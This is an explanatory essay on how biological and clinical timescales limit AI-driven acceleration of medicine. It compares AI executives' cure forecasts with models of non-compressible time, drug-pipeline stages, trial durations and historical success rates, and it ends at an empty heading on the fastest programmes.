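# Biological and clinical timescales as limits on rapid medical transformation

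## What is claimed, and the steps from a discovery to a healthier population

Medical research is slow partly because biological processes take time. A cell culture needs days to grow, a mouse may need months to develop a tumour, and a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks has to last until enough participants have had one. Other delays come from institutions, including ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals, regulatory review of new medicines and factory construction. How much artificial intelligence (AI) could shorten these delays became a subject of active debate around 2024, when the heads of leading AI companies began to forecast the end of most diseases within a decade or so. Much of the debate is about non-compressible time, the part of a project's duration that no added intelligence, money or labour can shorten.

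### The forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the most detailed forecast in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment through a computer, with millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again wrote that it was possibly one to two years away and possibly a good deal further.

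The wording of his predictions varies from disease to disease. He expects the "elimination of most cancer", meaning that reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases seem possible, with some rare malignancies remaining. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for most mental illness. He thinks Alzheimer's disease is preventable, but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He places heart disease, diabetes and autoimmune disease under the more modest heading "improved treatment". His list also includes a doubling of human lifespan to about 150 years, though he notes in a footnote that people might achieve this within the 5 to 10 years and not yet know it.

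Amodei calls all of this guesswork without a rigorous method, and his essay describes a world in which everything goes right with AI. On a timeline he considers aggressive, the list would be complete 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might one day help to cure all diseases. He said the end of disease was within reach, "Maybe within the next decade or so", as transcribed by the blog Fanatical Futurist (2025). CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* also has the phrase "could be within reach". Hassabis attached no explicit condition, but "maybe" and "within reach" make the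 prediction tentative. By February 2026 he was predicting a vaguer event over a longer period. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him expecting a golden era of discovery in "10, 15 years' time", when medicine would no longer look as it does today.

Amodei has since returned to the subject several times. On 15 August 2026 he wrote on X that telling people AI will cure cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it deceptive. He conceded in the same post, excerpted in Willison (2026), that AI companies, including Anthropic, have not yet delivered on their big promises, and that they will win trust by "actually curing cancer". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology.

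Amodei did not soften his forecast. On 23 September, after Anthropic's model Claude had found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes, he said that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. A Chinese-language report, Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), includes his condition that AI be applied at every step of biomedical research and development. On 10 November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, compares that sentence with the more careful letter from the company's founders, who write of "potentially curing" such diseases and of bringing cures "within reach".

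In 2024 Amodei counted from the arrival of powerful AI, but in November 2026 he counted from the day he spoke. The latest dates in the two forecasts are still nearly the same, around 2036.

### Five different claims

Karl Lauterbach, a physician and Germany's former health minister, replied to the November video that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. How far he and Amodei actually disagree depends on what "curing" covers. People in this debate use the word for at least five things:

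1. Researchers find candidate cures. They have a molecule, or a cell or gene therapy, that ought to work.
2. Researchers prove one cure. Trials in people have shown that a treatment cures one disease, or one form of it.
3. Most diseases become curable. For most diseases, a treatment with that kind of proof exists.
4. Doctors cure most patients. The treatments have reached the people who are ill, and have worked in them.
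5. Aging stops. The body no longer deteriorates with the years, or medicine repairs the damage as fast as it builds up.

Many of the boldest claims concern only finding candidate treatments. Colin Murdoch, then president of Isomorphic Labs, told Fortune (2025) that he hoped one day to name a disease, "click a button" and get the design for a drug. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in September 2025 that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI might "figure out how to cure cancer", as quoted in the AI newsletter Transformer. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) reports Hassabis's hope that discovery will soon take months instead of years. On a podcast summarised by Hvylya, he said he expected a complete drug-design system within five to ten years and treated clinical trials as a separate, harder problem.

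He distinguished finding a drug from validating it most clearly in a June 2026 interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026). He said nobody would simply trust a model's output about a drug, and researchers would still have to test it in the laboratory and in clinical trials. In his view, most of the time goes into the search, and validation is the final step. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI could eventually take five years off discovery, but that human safety trials would remain.

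Proving one cure also falls far short of curing most diseases. "Cancer" is a family of hundreds of diseases, and Amodei counts some leukaemias as largely cured already by CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack the cancer and put them back. A claim that "AI cured cancer" could therefore refer to a cure for one leukaemia that doesn't work on any pancreatic tumour.

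The step from curable diseases to cured patients is easier to overlook. A good measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, but measles still kills tens of thousands of people a year, most of them young children. Amodei's 95% fall in cancer deaths is a claim about patients, because death rates fall only when people get the treatment. "Relics of the past" is also a claim about patients. Amodei is more careful about infectious disease, and says that worldwide eradication would depend on poverty and inequality as well as on the science.

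Lifespan could double if aging slowed to half its usual speed, without stopping. Amodei also raises the possibility of "escape velocity", in which lifespans of 150 might give most people alive today enough time for further treatments to arrive, so that they could live as long as they want. He adds that nobody can guarantee this is biologically possible.

### From a target to a patient

An idea goes through a fairly standard series of steps before it makes a population healthier. Statins, the common cholesterol-lowering pills, are a convenient example because they went through every step.

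Developers usually start from a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity they want to change. They need to know whether the target helps to cause the disease or merely accompanies it. For statins, the target was an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. Developers then search for a substance that acts on the target, reaches the right tissue and largely spares the rest of the body. In the early 1970s the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo tested extracts from thousands of fungi and other microbes before he found one that blocked the enzyme well. Hassabis wants to speed up this kind of search.

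Developers then use laboratory and animal tests to find out whether the substance does in living tissue what it did in the test tube, whether it is safe enough to try in humans, and at what dose. The results can be misleadingly good or misleadingly bad. In 1980 Merck halted human trials of its statin, lovastatin, because of reports that a close chemical relative had caused tumours in dogs. Further animal studies of lovastatin found no such tumours, and Merck resumed the trials.

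Trials in people come in three phases:

- In phase 1, researchers give rising doses to a small group, often a few dozen healthy volunteers, to learn what the body tolerates and how long the drug stays in it. (For many cancer drugs the volunteers are patients.)
- In phase 2, they treat perhaps a hundred or a few hundred patients, looking for a first sign that the drug works and for the best dose.
- In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or with the existing treatment, in hundreds or thousands of patients. They want to know whether it helps by enough to matter, and what harm it does. A trial whose result is supposed to decide approval is a pivotal trial, and most pivotal trials are phase 3.

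A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, then reviews the file and judges whether the evidence supports the company's claims about the drug, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a defined group of patients. The manufacturer also has to show that it can make every batch to the same standard and in sufficient quantity. This is routine for most pills but much harder for a treatment like CAR-T, because the manufacturer usually has to make a separate batch from each patient's own cells. For the drug to improve health, someone then has to diagnose the patients, prescribe it and pay for it, and the patients have to take it.

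Monitoring continues after approval because trials are too small to catch rare harms. Suppose a side effect affects one patient in 10,000. In a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. Bayer withdrew the statin cerivastatin in 2001, four years after its first approval, once doctors had linked it to fatal muscle breakdown.

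The steps do not have to happen in strict order. A company can build its factory while phase 3 is still running, if it is willing to lose the money should the trial fail. Failure is common, and developers call the share of candidates that drop out at each stage attrition. A candidate cure needs only a target, a molecule and some encouraging laboratory or animal results. A proven cure normally needs phase 3 as well. For a health system to cure most patients, every step must be completed for each disease.

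### How a trial produces an answer

Phase 3 trials depend on randomisation, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment and who gets the comparison. Without it, the people who take a drug may differ from those who do not in ways that affect their health more than the drug does. For years, studies that only observed women after menopause found fewer heart attacks among those who took hormones. When researchers in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, randomly assigned women to combined hormones or a placebo, the hormone group had slightly more heart attacks. The women who chose hormones in the earlier studies were probably healthier and better off to begin with.

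A trial's endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge the treatment. A clinical endpoint is something patients experience directly, such as a stroke, a fracture or death. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for a clinical endpoint because it changes sooner. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, randomised 4,444 people with heart disease to a statin or a placebo. A blood test could show the drop in cholesterol, the surrogate endpoint, within weeks, but establishing the difference in deaths took a median follow-up of 5.4 years. In that study, 12% of the placebo group died, compared with 8% of the statin group. Research on aging badly needs a surrogate endpoint because survival takes decades to measure. Amodei guesses that the field's most important missing piece is a marker of aging that stays reliable even when researchers select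 treatments for their effect on it.

Those five years are the trial's latency, the time from starting an experiment or trial to having its answer. Throughput is the number of experiments or trials that can run at the same time. With enough money and patients, researchers could run ten such trials at once on ten drugs and have ten answers after five years. Throughput would be ten times higher, but latency would be the same. The difference matters most when each trial builds on the last. If a problem takes k rounds in sequence and each round has a latency of L years, the work takes at least k × L years, however many experiments run in each round. For example, three five-year rounds take at least fifteen years.

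Amodei builds this constraint into his forecast. He writes that experiments take a certain amount of time and that, although much can happen in parallel, researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic alone. He is therefore open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. His timetable depends on how many rounds of experiments a cure needs and how long each round lasts. For drugs that work very well, he argues that the whole path could take about a year.

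## Models of how far faster thinking shortens biomedical research

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, give a simple formula for how much AI could shorten a project that contains some non-compressible time:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Their worked example is a 36-month laboratory project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, designing experiments, analysing data and writing up. The other 12 months are physical work at the bench, and 3 of those are biological waiting. If AI makes the cognitive work 100 times faster and the physical work 25 times faster, the project takes

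24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months.

The whole project is then ten times faster, and the 3 months of waiting go from 8% of its length to 83%. Even infinitely fast work would leave those 3 months, so the project can never become more than twelve times faster. This relation is known in computer science as Amdahl's law, which *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives for programs running on many processors. If a fraction τ of a task runs s times faster, the whole task runs 1/(1 − τ + τ/s) times faster, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − τ) however large s is.

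The tenfold gain requires both thinking and bench work to speed up. If thinking becomes 100 times faster but bench work does not speed up, the project still takes 12.2 months. If both become twice as fast, which Hebenstreit and colleagues think current AI can achieve, it takes 19.5 months.

### Where the factors come from, and what the experts disputed

Hebenstreit and colleagues took their factors from a review of literature up to March 2025, where they found 20 reported speed-ups across 16 publications. The speed-ups were either below threefold or above tenfold. In the higher group, the AI system PaperQA2 wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, a task that human editors report takes 10 to 40 hours, and a robotic chemist ran 688 experiments in 8 days, roughly 40 times the manual rate. In the lower group, another robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

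The robotic chemist handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock, so much of its advantage was in throughput, not latency. Hebenstreit and colleagues note this distinction, but their formula still divides a duration by factors like this one. A 25-fold rise in throughput shortens a project 25-fold only if no experiment depends on another's results.

They also count ethics approval and journal publication as cognitive work, and assume both can be done 100 times faster. Ethics approval now takes 50 to 138 days on average, and going from preprint to published paper takes 199 days, which is longer than the whole accelerated project. At 100 times the speed, journals would have to finish in two days. That is conceivable, since reviewers spend only about six hours on each review, but journals would have to change how they work.

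Some of the study's limitations make its estimate too cautious. Hebenstreit and colleagues considered only faster versions of today's methods, not the possibility that simulation replaces some experiments or that AI chooses experiments well enough that researchers need fewer. Either change would shorten the 3 fixed months.

Eight senior biomedical researchers then compared the speedup factors with projects they had led. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. All seven who rated experiment design thought a 100-fold speedup was too high, and seven of eight thought the same for hypothesis generation. Seven of eight also rejected a 25-fold speedup for running the experiments. They were more open to the speedups for paperwork, which four of seven found plausible for ethics approval and four of eight for writing manuscripts. All eight expected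 the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

Eight people are too few to give a reliable estimate, and none of them had used the technology they were judging. But their doubts about running experiments fit what laboratory workers report. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. It took six months to find the cause, a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket. A robot that repeated the protocol 25 times faster would have kept failing unless it could also notice the residue in the dish.

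### A ten-year drug programme

A drug programme involves far more waiting than a PhD project, because researchers have to enrol patients in trials and then follow them. If a programme takes ten years from target to approval, the formula gives the following totals, depending on how many of those years are fixed.

| Fixed years | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Greatest possible gain |
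|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.08 years | 5-fold |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 2-fold |
| 7 | 8.5 years | 7.3 years | 7.03 years | 1.4-fold |

Going from 10-fold to 100-fold acceleration saves less than nine months in the best row and about three months in the worst. Making one fixed year compressible saves almost eleven months, even if the AI is only ten times faster. Beyond a fairly modest AI speedup, most of the disagreement about dates should therefore be about which waits are fixed.

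The table also assumes that the first attempt works. With seven fixed years, a programme that began on the day powerful AI arrived would just fit into Amodei's 5 to 10 years, but if it failed, there would be no time for a second attempt. With five fixed years, a second attempt would end in year 11. With two, there would be time for three attempts.

### When each trial depends on the last

Drug candidates can sometimes be tested in parallel. About 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If 22 candidates each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%, and testing all 22 at once takes no longer than testing the slowest of them. Testing candidates one after another would take ten attempts on average to reach the first success.

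That calculation depends heavily on the drugs succeeding or failing independently. Twenty-two drugs aimed at the same wrong target will fail together, and researchers may need to see that failure before they can design something better. If k rounds run in sequence, the total time is k × (c/a + n), where c is the compressible time in each round, n is the fixed time in each round, and a is the acceleration factor. Adding laboratories or money doesn't change k or n.

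CAR-T therapy went through such a chain. *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, by the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, describes how the first engineered immune cells killed cancer cells well in the laboratory in the mid-2000s but achieved little in patients. Researchers ran closely measured trials, usually with fewer than ten people, and found that the cells reached the blood and recognised the cancer but soon faded. The design lacked a second activating signal that immune cells need to keep working. In 2011, Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania published results with redesigned cells, which multiplied more than a thousandfold in the body and lasted for months. The group reported remissions in two children with a faster-growing leukaemia in 2013, and the first product won approval in 2017.

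Running a hundred copies of the first trial would have given stronger evidence that the first design failed, but wouldn't have shown how the second would perform. Still, it isn't obvious that the chain had to be so long. Immunologists had known about the second signal for decades, and a better designer might have included it from the start or tested both versions at once. Amodei makes this point in a footnote, where he says AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second can address the key questions directly. But June's team wrote that they had not expected such a low dose to work, so thinking alone probably wouldn't have revealed everything they learned.

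AI already seems to be reducing both the number of rounds of laboratory work and the length of each round. The drug maker Novo Nordisk says it has gone from about eight rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule to three, and from eight weeks per round to four, according to 凤凰网's *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. That would cut the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Seven large companies told Reuters that AI had cut the time to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). These are the companies' own figures, and they concern the part of the programme where results arrive in weeks. Saving a year there shortens a ten-year programme to nine years.

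Testing many candidates at once also takes patients, hospitals and staff. A machine-learning researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* says the field rarely lacks interesting ideas at the start, and that the difficulty is testing each one. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. If AI produces ten times as many candidates and trial capacity stays the same, each candidate could even wait longer for a trial.

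### Amodei's case for about a year per drug

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

He gives several reasons for the tenfold rate, from which he derives his forecast. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that the discoveries come from skill rather than a long blind search. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. He also believes that most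 of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many of them in parallel.

CRISPR's history only partly supports him. Better thinking might have eliminated the 25-year delay before anyone recognized its usefulness. But another eleven years passed between the key laboratory paper in 2012 and the first approval of a CRISPR medicine in late 2023, and much of that time went into development and trials.

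Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients and gives regulators an easier decision. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He concludes that his forecast is compatible with about a year per drug, with many drugs in parallel and "a few tries" at each.

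The arithmetic is correct. If AI needed two years to find the right tools and targets, and a disease then needed three attempts of one year each, the cure would arrive in year five. With four years per attempt, it would arrive in year fourteen. The vaccines are a favourable example, though. Their trials gave an answer within months partly because the vaccines worked, but also because the trials were very large and the pandemic was infecting participants at a high rate.

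### Teslo's reply

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on this, remarking that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei answered that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, published the same year, criticizes the exchange and attributes to Amodei the prediction that trials will take one year. In the transcript Patel supposes the year, but Teslo's criticism still applies to Amodei because his essay gives a similar figure for the whole path.

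Teslo's main objection is that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. AI may raise the chance of success, but the speed depends on how long it takes to recruit, say, a thousand patients at ten hospitals, satisfy regulators, and observe the outcome that the trial measures. Her best evidence comes from trials for osteoporosis, the loss of bone in later life. Tests in rats without ovaries predict unusually well how a drug will act on human bone, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone. Only two candidate drugs for osteoporosis remain in late-stage development.

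This shows that confidence in a drug does not by itself shorten its trial. Amodei was talking about the size of the effect, not the chance of success, so this doesn't quite refute him. A drug can be almost certain to work and still work only moderately well, as many bone drugs do. But there is a limit to how much even a very large effect could shorten an osteoporosis trial. If a drug prevented every fracture, researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group.

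Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that reaching the market one year sooner raises investment in a therapy by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drug candidates for all diseases but does not shorten trials, she expects investment to go to diseases where trials give results quickly, and aging research to lag behind.

Her other objection is that developers train most drug-discovery models on cell and animal experiments, which often fail to predict results in humans. Predicting those results with near certainty would require rich data from people, and the right kind comes mainly from trials. Trials are still slow, which limits how quickly the models can improve.

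Some of that slowness comes from regulation rather than biology. In Australia, an ethics committee can clear most early trials, and researchers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that dosing starts about twice as fast there as in the United States. Waits like this are hard to fit into the formula because governments can shorten them by changing the rules, which a smarter model can't do on its own. Amodei told Patel that AI would speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", and he wants regulators to reform it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) also predicts a wave of drug candidates, but warns that companies will use it to press for weaker evidence standards.

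### Could more capable AI find faster methods?

A commenter on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press objected that Teslo had the wrong kind of AI in mind. Today's drug-design programs need more human data, but a system as capable as the best researchers would need no more than those researchers do. It might also invent quicker ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's cells. If it could cure a disease in a test system 100 times faster than a trial, with 99% certainty that the cure would carry over to people, the remaining trials might take only a couple of years. The commenter argued that few people would insist on a 15-year study if every patient with a chronic disease were healthy a few months into a trial.

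Teslo answered that John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, was no better at discovering drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The commenter replied that von Neumann helped to invent the computer, which later contributed to many drugs. This is a good argument that intelligence can change a field's methods, but a weaker one that it can do so quickly, because decades passed before computers made much difference to medicine.

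Amodei makes a version of the same argument in his essay. He expects the physical world to hold AI back at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of the limits later, for instance by using cells to learn what now requires live animals. Some waits that seem fixed depend on the method. McCarty notes that a routine cloning job can take a week partly because the DNA is copied inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in under 10 minutes, and chemical methods might not need living cells at all. The French company Sanofi says that AI let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug and save at least a year, as 凤凰网 reports. Skipping a study saves more time than speeding it up could, provided that the dose turns out to be right.

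Much then depends on whether a test system can predict human results with 99% accuracy, which can only be shown by comparing its predictions with what happens to people. By a standard statistical rule, after n correct predictions and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a claim of 99% would need about 300 correct predictions in a row. Developers could use finished trials for this if they had kept the results out of the system's training. But a treatment that works in an entirely new way, or a result that takes ten years to appear, would have few precedents to check against.

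The dispute is therefore about how often researchers need unexpected results from patients to get a cure's design right, how soon a large benefit becomes visible, and whether any faster test can replace testing in patients. CAR-T gives each side some support. The 2017 approval was based on a phase 2 trial in which 82% of patients had a complete remission from a leukaemia that had previously killed most patients within five years. That is the kind of quick, clear result Amodei expects. But developing a treatment that effective had taken more than a decade of small trials, each building on the last.

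## How long past medicines took and how many failed

The ten-year drug programme in the calculations above is shorter than most real ones. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) measured the time from first human testing to approval for 405 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. The median was 8.3 years and hardly changed over the decade. The fastest drug took 2.7 years and the slowest more than 20.

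Discovery and animal testing come before all of that. In a 2010 model of the industry, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly allowed 5.5 years for this work: one year to find substances that act on the target, three and a half to turn one of them into a usable drug, and one for the final laboratory and animal tests. Small companies seem to need about as long. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies whose drugs won approval between 2017 and 2023. The median time from first financing was 5.1 years to the start of human trials and 13.5 years to approval.

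Whole technologies take even longer. *Timelines of translational science* gives a median of 36 years from the start of a technology to the first approved drug that uses it, with 29 years passing before the first human trial. Very little of those 29 years can have been spent waiting for patients. Amodei's argument about discoveries that people could have made decades earlier is strongest for this period.

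BIO (2021), the American biotechnology trade association, reports an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval for the decade to 2020. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* splits this into 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 for phase 2, 3.3 for phase 3 and 1.3 for regulatory review. The average is higher than Brown's median partly because a few very slow drugs raise it.

Newer drugs have not been noticeably faster. Smith, Hart and colleagues' *Accelerating Drug Development* again found a median of about 8 years for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding COVID-19 products. The middle half of the cancer drugs took between 5.7 and 11.8 years. Their employer IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, also publishes a yearly figure for the whole industry. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 8.9 years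 for 2024, and IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives 10 years for 2025, an apparently sharp slowdown. But IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) had put 2024 at 9.3 years, so small changes in this series may mean little.

Most of these durations come from drugs that succeeded, but failures can take even longer. For multiple sclerosis drugs, the median time from the first animal study was 9 years to approval and 11 years to clinical failure, according to *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* If the first promising idea for treating a disease turns out to be wrong, researchers could therefore lose a decade before trying the second, unless they test both at once.

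### How many candidates fail

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculates that a drug entering phase 1 has a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. He used 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, counting each drug once for every disease it was meant to treat. The success rates were 47.3% in phase 1, 28.0% in phase 2, 55.0% in phase 3 and 91.8% at regulatory review. At those rates, of 1,000 candidates entering phase 1, 473 would reach phase 2, 132 would reach phase 3, 73 would be submitted for regulatory review and 67 would be approved.

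Estimates of the clinical trial success rate depend heavily on the method. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) applied two methods to the same database. First they followed each programme from its earliest recorded trial to its last. If the records showed a phase 1 and a phase 3 trial with nothing between them, they assumed that a successful phase 2 trial had gone unrecorded. This gave a success rate of 13.8%. Then they used the older method, which counts only the recorded moves from one phase to the next and multiplies the rates together. This gave 6.9%.

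Wong and colleagues prefer the first method because the older one misses successes with incomplete records. But a drug that failed in an unrecorded phase 1 trial doesn't appear in the records, so 13.8% could still be too high. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also object to the older method. They compare the number of drugs that enter phase 1 with the number the FDA approves.

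The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If a company tests a drug against six cancers and wins approval for one, that is one success in six programmes, but also one success for one drug. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead disease, the rate rose from 13.8% to 21.6%. Cancer made up about 42% of all their programmes, and leaving it out raised the rate from 13.8% to 20.9%.

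| Disease area | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015, following each programme | Chancellor, 2014–2023, multiplying phase rates |
|---|---|---|
| All diseases | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| Cancer | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Infectious disease | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| Autoimmune disease | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Eye disease | 32.6% | 11.2% |

Cancer has a low success rate in both columns. Heart disease has one of the highest rates in one column and a below-average rate in the other. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* gives a third estimate of 4.1% for cancer and 7.1% for heart disease. The low rate for cancer drugs is therefore fairly secure, but forecasts of cures for heart disease could use rates that differ fourfold.

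The success rate affects how many candidates must be tested in parallel. A 90% chance of at least one approval requires 22 independent candidates if each has a 10% chance of success, 16 if each has a 13.8% chance, and 33 if each has a 6.9% chance.

Chancellor's rate is lower than the 10.4% that the same database gave in 2014, but some of the decline may reflect better decisions. The share of drugs passing phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Companies now often enrol patients in phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit, so they drop weak candidates sooner and spend less time on them.

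Drug failure rates show no clear trend from the 1960s to the 2010s. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined results from 32 publications and found average failure rates of 89.7% in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. They attribute about 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work, did harm, or behaved badly in the body. The rest were mainly commercial decisions or had no disclosed reason. Several of them work for groups that promote or sell alternatives to animal testing, which is a reason for caution about their conclusions on animals, but the failure counts come from other people's papers.

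Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first test of whether a drug helps patients. Until then, the evidence that the drug's target matters in humans comes from cells, animals and sometimes human genetics. Companies also have a strong reason to stop development there, because phase 3 is far more expensive. A trial of a hundred patients can show a benefit by chance, so some ineffective drugs pass phase 2 and fail in phase 3 instead.

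If better science doubled the phase 2 success rate from 28% to 56% and nothing else changed, the 6.7% overall success rate that Chancellor reports would rise to 13.4%. Twice as many drugs would be approved, but each trial would take as long as before.

### Where the time in a trial goes

Before a trial can enrol anyone, the company has to find hospitals, agree contracts and budgets, and get ethics approval, none of which depends on biology. Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development's *First Comprehensive Clinical Site Initiation Benchmark* (2018) puts this start-up work at 31.4 weeks for phase 2 and 3 trials, a month longer than ten years earlier. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018) reports that tasks such as negotiating contracts and budgets took about 61% of that time. Hospitals that have worked with the company before are quicker, according to *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance,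 and Perceptions* (2018), which suggests that standing networks of hospitals could remove much of the delay.

Recruitment takes longer and is harder to classify as biological or institutional. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the typical enrolment period rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) attributes this largely to the number of cancer trials. Biology determines how many people have a disease and how many new cases appear each month, but institutions mostly determine how many of those people hear about a trial, live near a participating hospital and meet the trial's entry rules. Companies also seem to plan for slow recruitment, since most studies in *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024) enrolled more people than planned and took less time than expected.

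Treatment and follow-up account for most of the time that can't be shortened. Wong and colleagues found median trial lengths of 1.6 years in phase 1, 2.9 in phase 2 and 3.8 in phase 3. If a phase 3 trial spends 16 months enrolling, about two and a half years remain, mostly for treating and observing the last patients to join. Treatment and follow-up can take anywhere from weeks for an antibiotic to more than five years for the simvastatin trial described earlier.

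Analysis and review come last. Wong and colleagues assume about six months to prepare an application after phase 3. The FDA then aims to decide within ten months, or six for drugs with priority. Its fastest decision in Brown's sample took 75 days, for the leukaemia drug blinatumomab. Rejection delays drugs much more than slow reading does. Drugs that were not approved in the first round spent an extra 829 days under review, though some of that time may have gone on new trials.

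Programmes also sit idle between trials while companies study results, raise money and plan the next phase. IQVIA put these gaps at 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted research. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a programme is biological. Subtracting 17 months of gaps, 16 months of regulatory review and three recruitment periods of 16 months each from BIO's 10.5 years (126 months) leaves about 45 months for treatment, follow-up, start-up and analysis. The estimate mixes averages and medians from different samples, and recruitment can't fall to zero. Still, it suggests that institutions and recruitment account for more than half of the time a typical drug spends in human testing.

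### The fastest programmes

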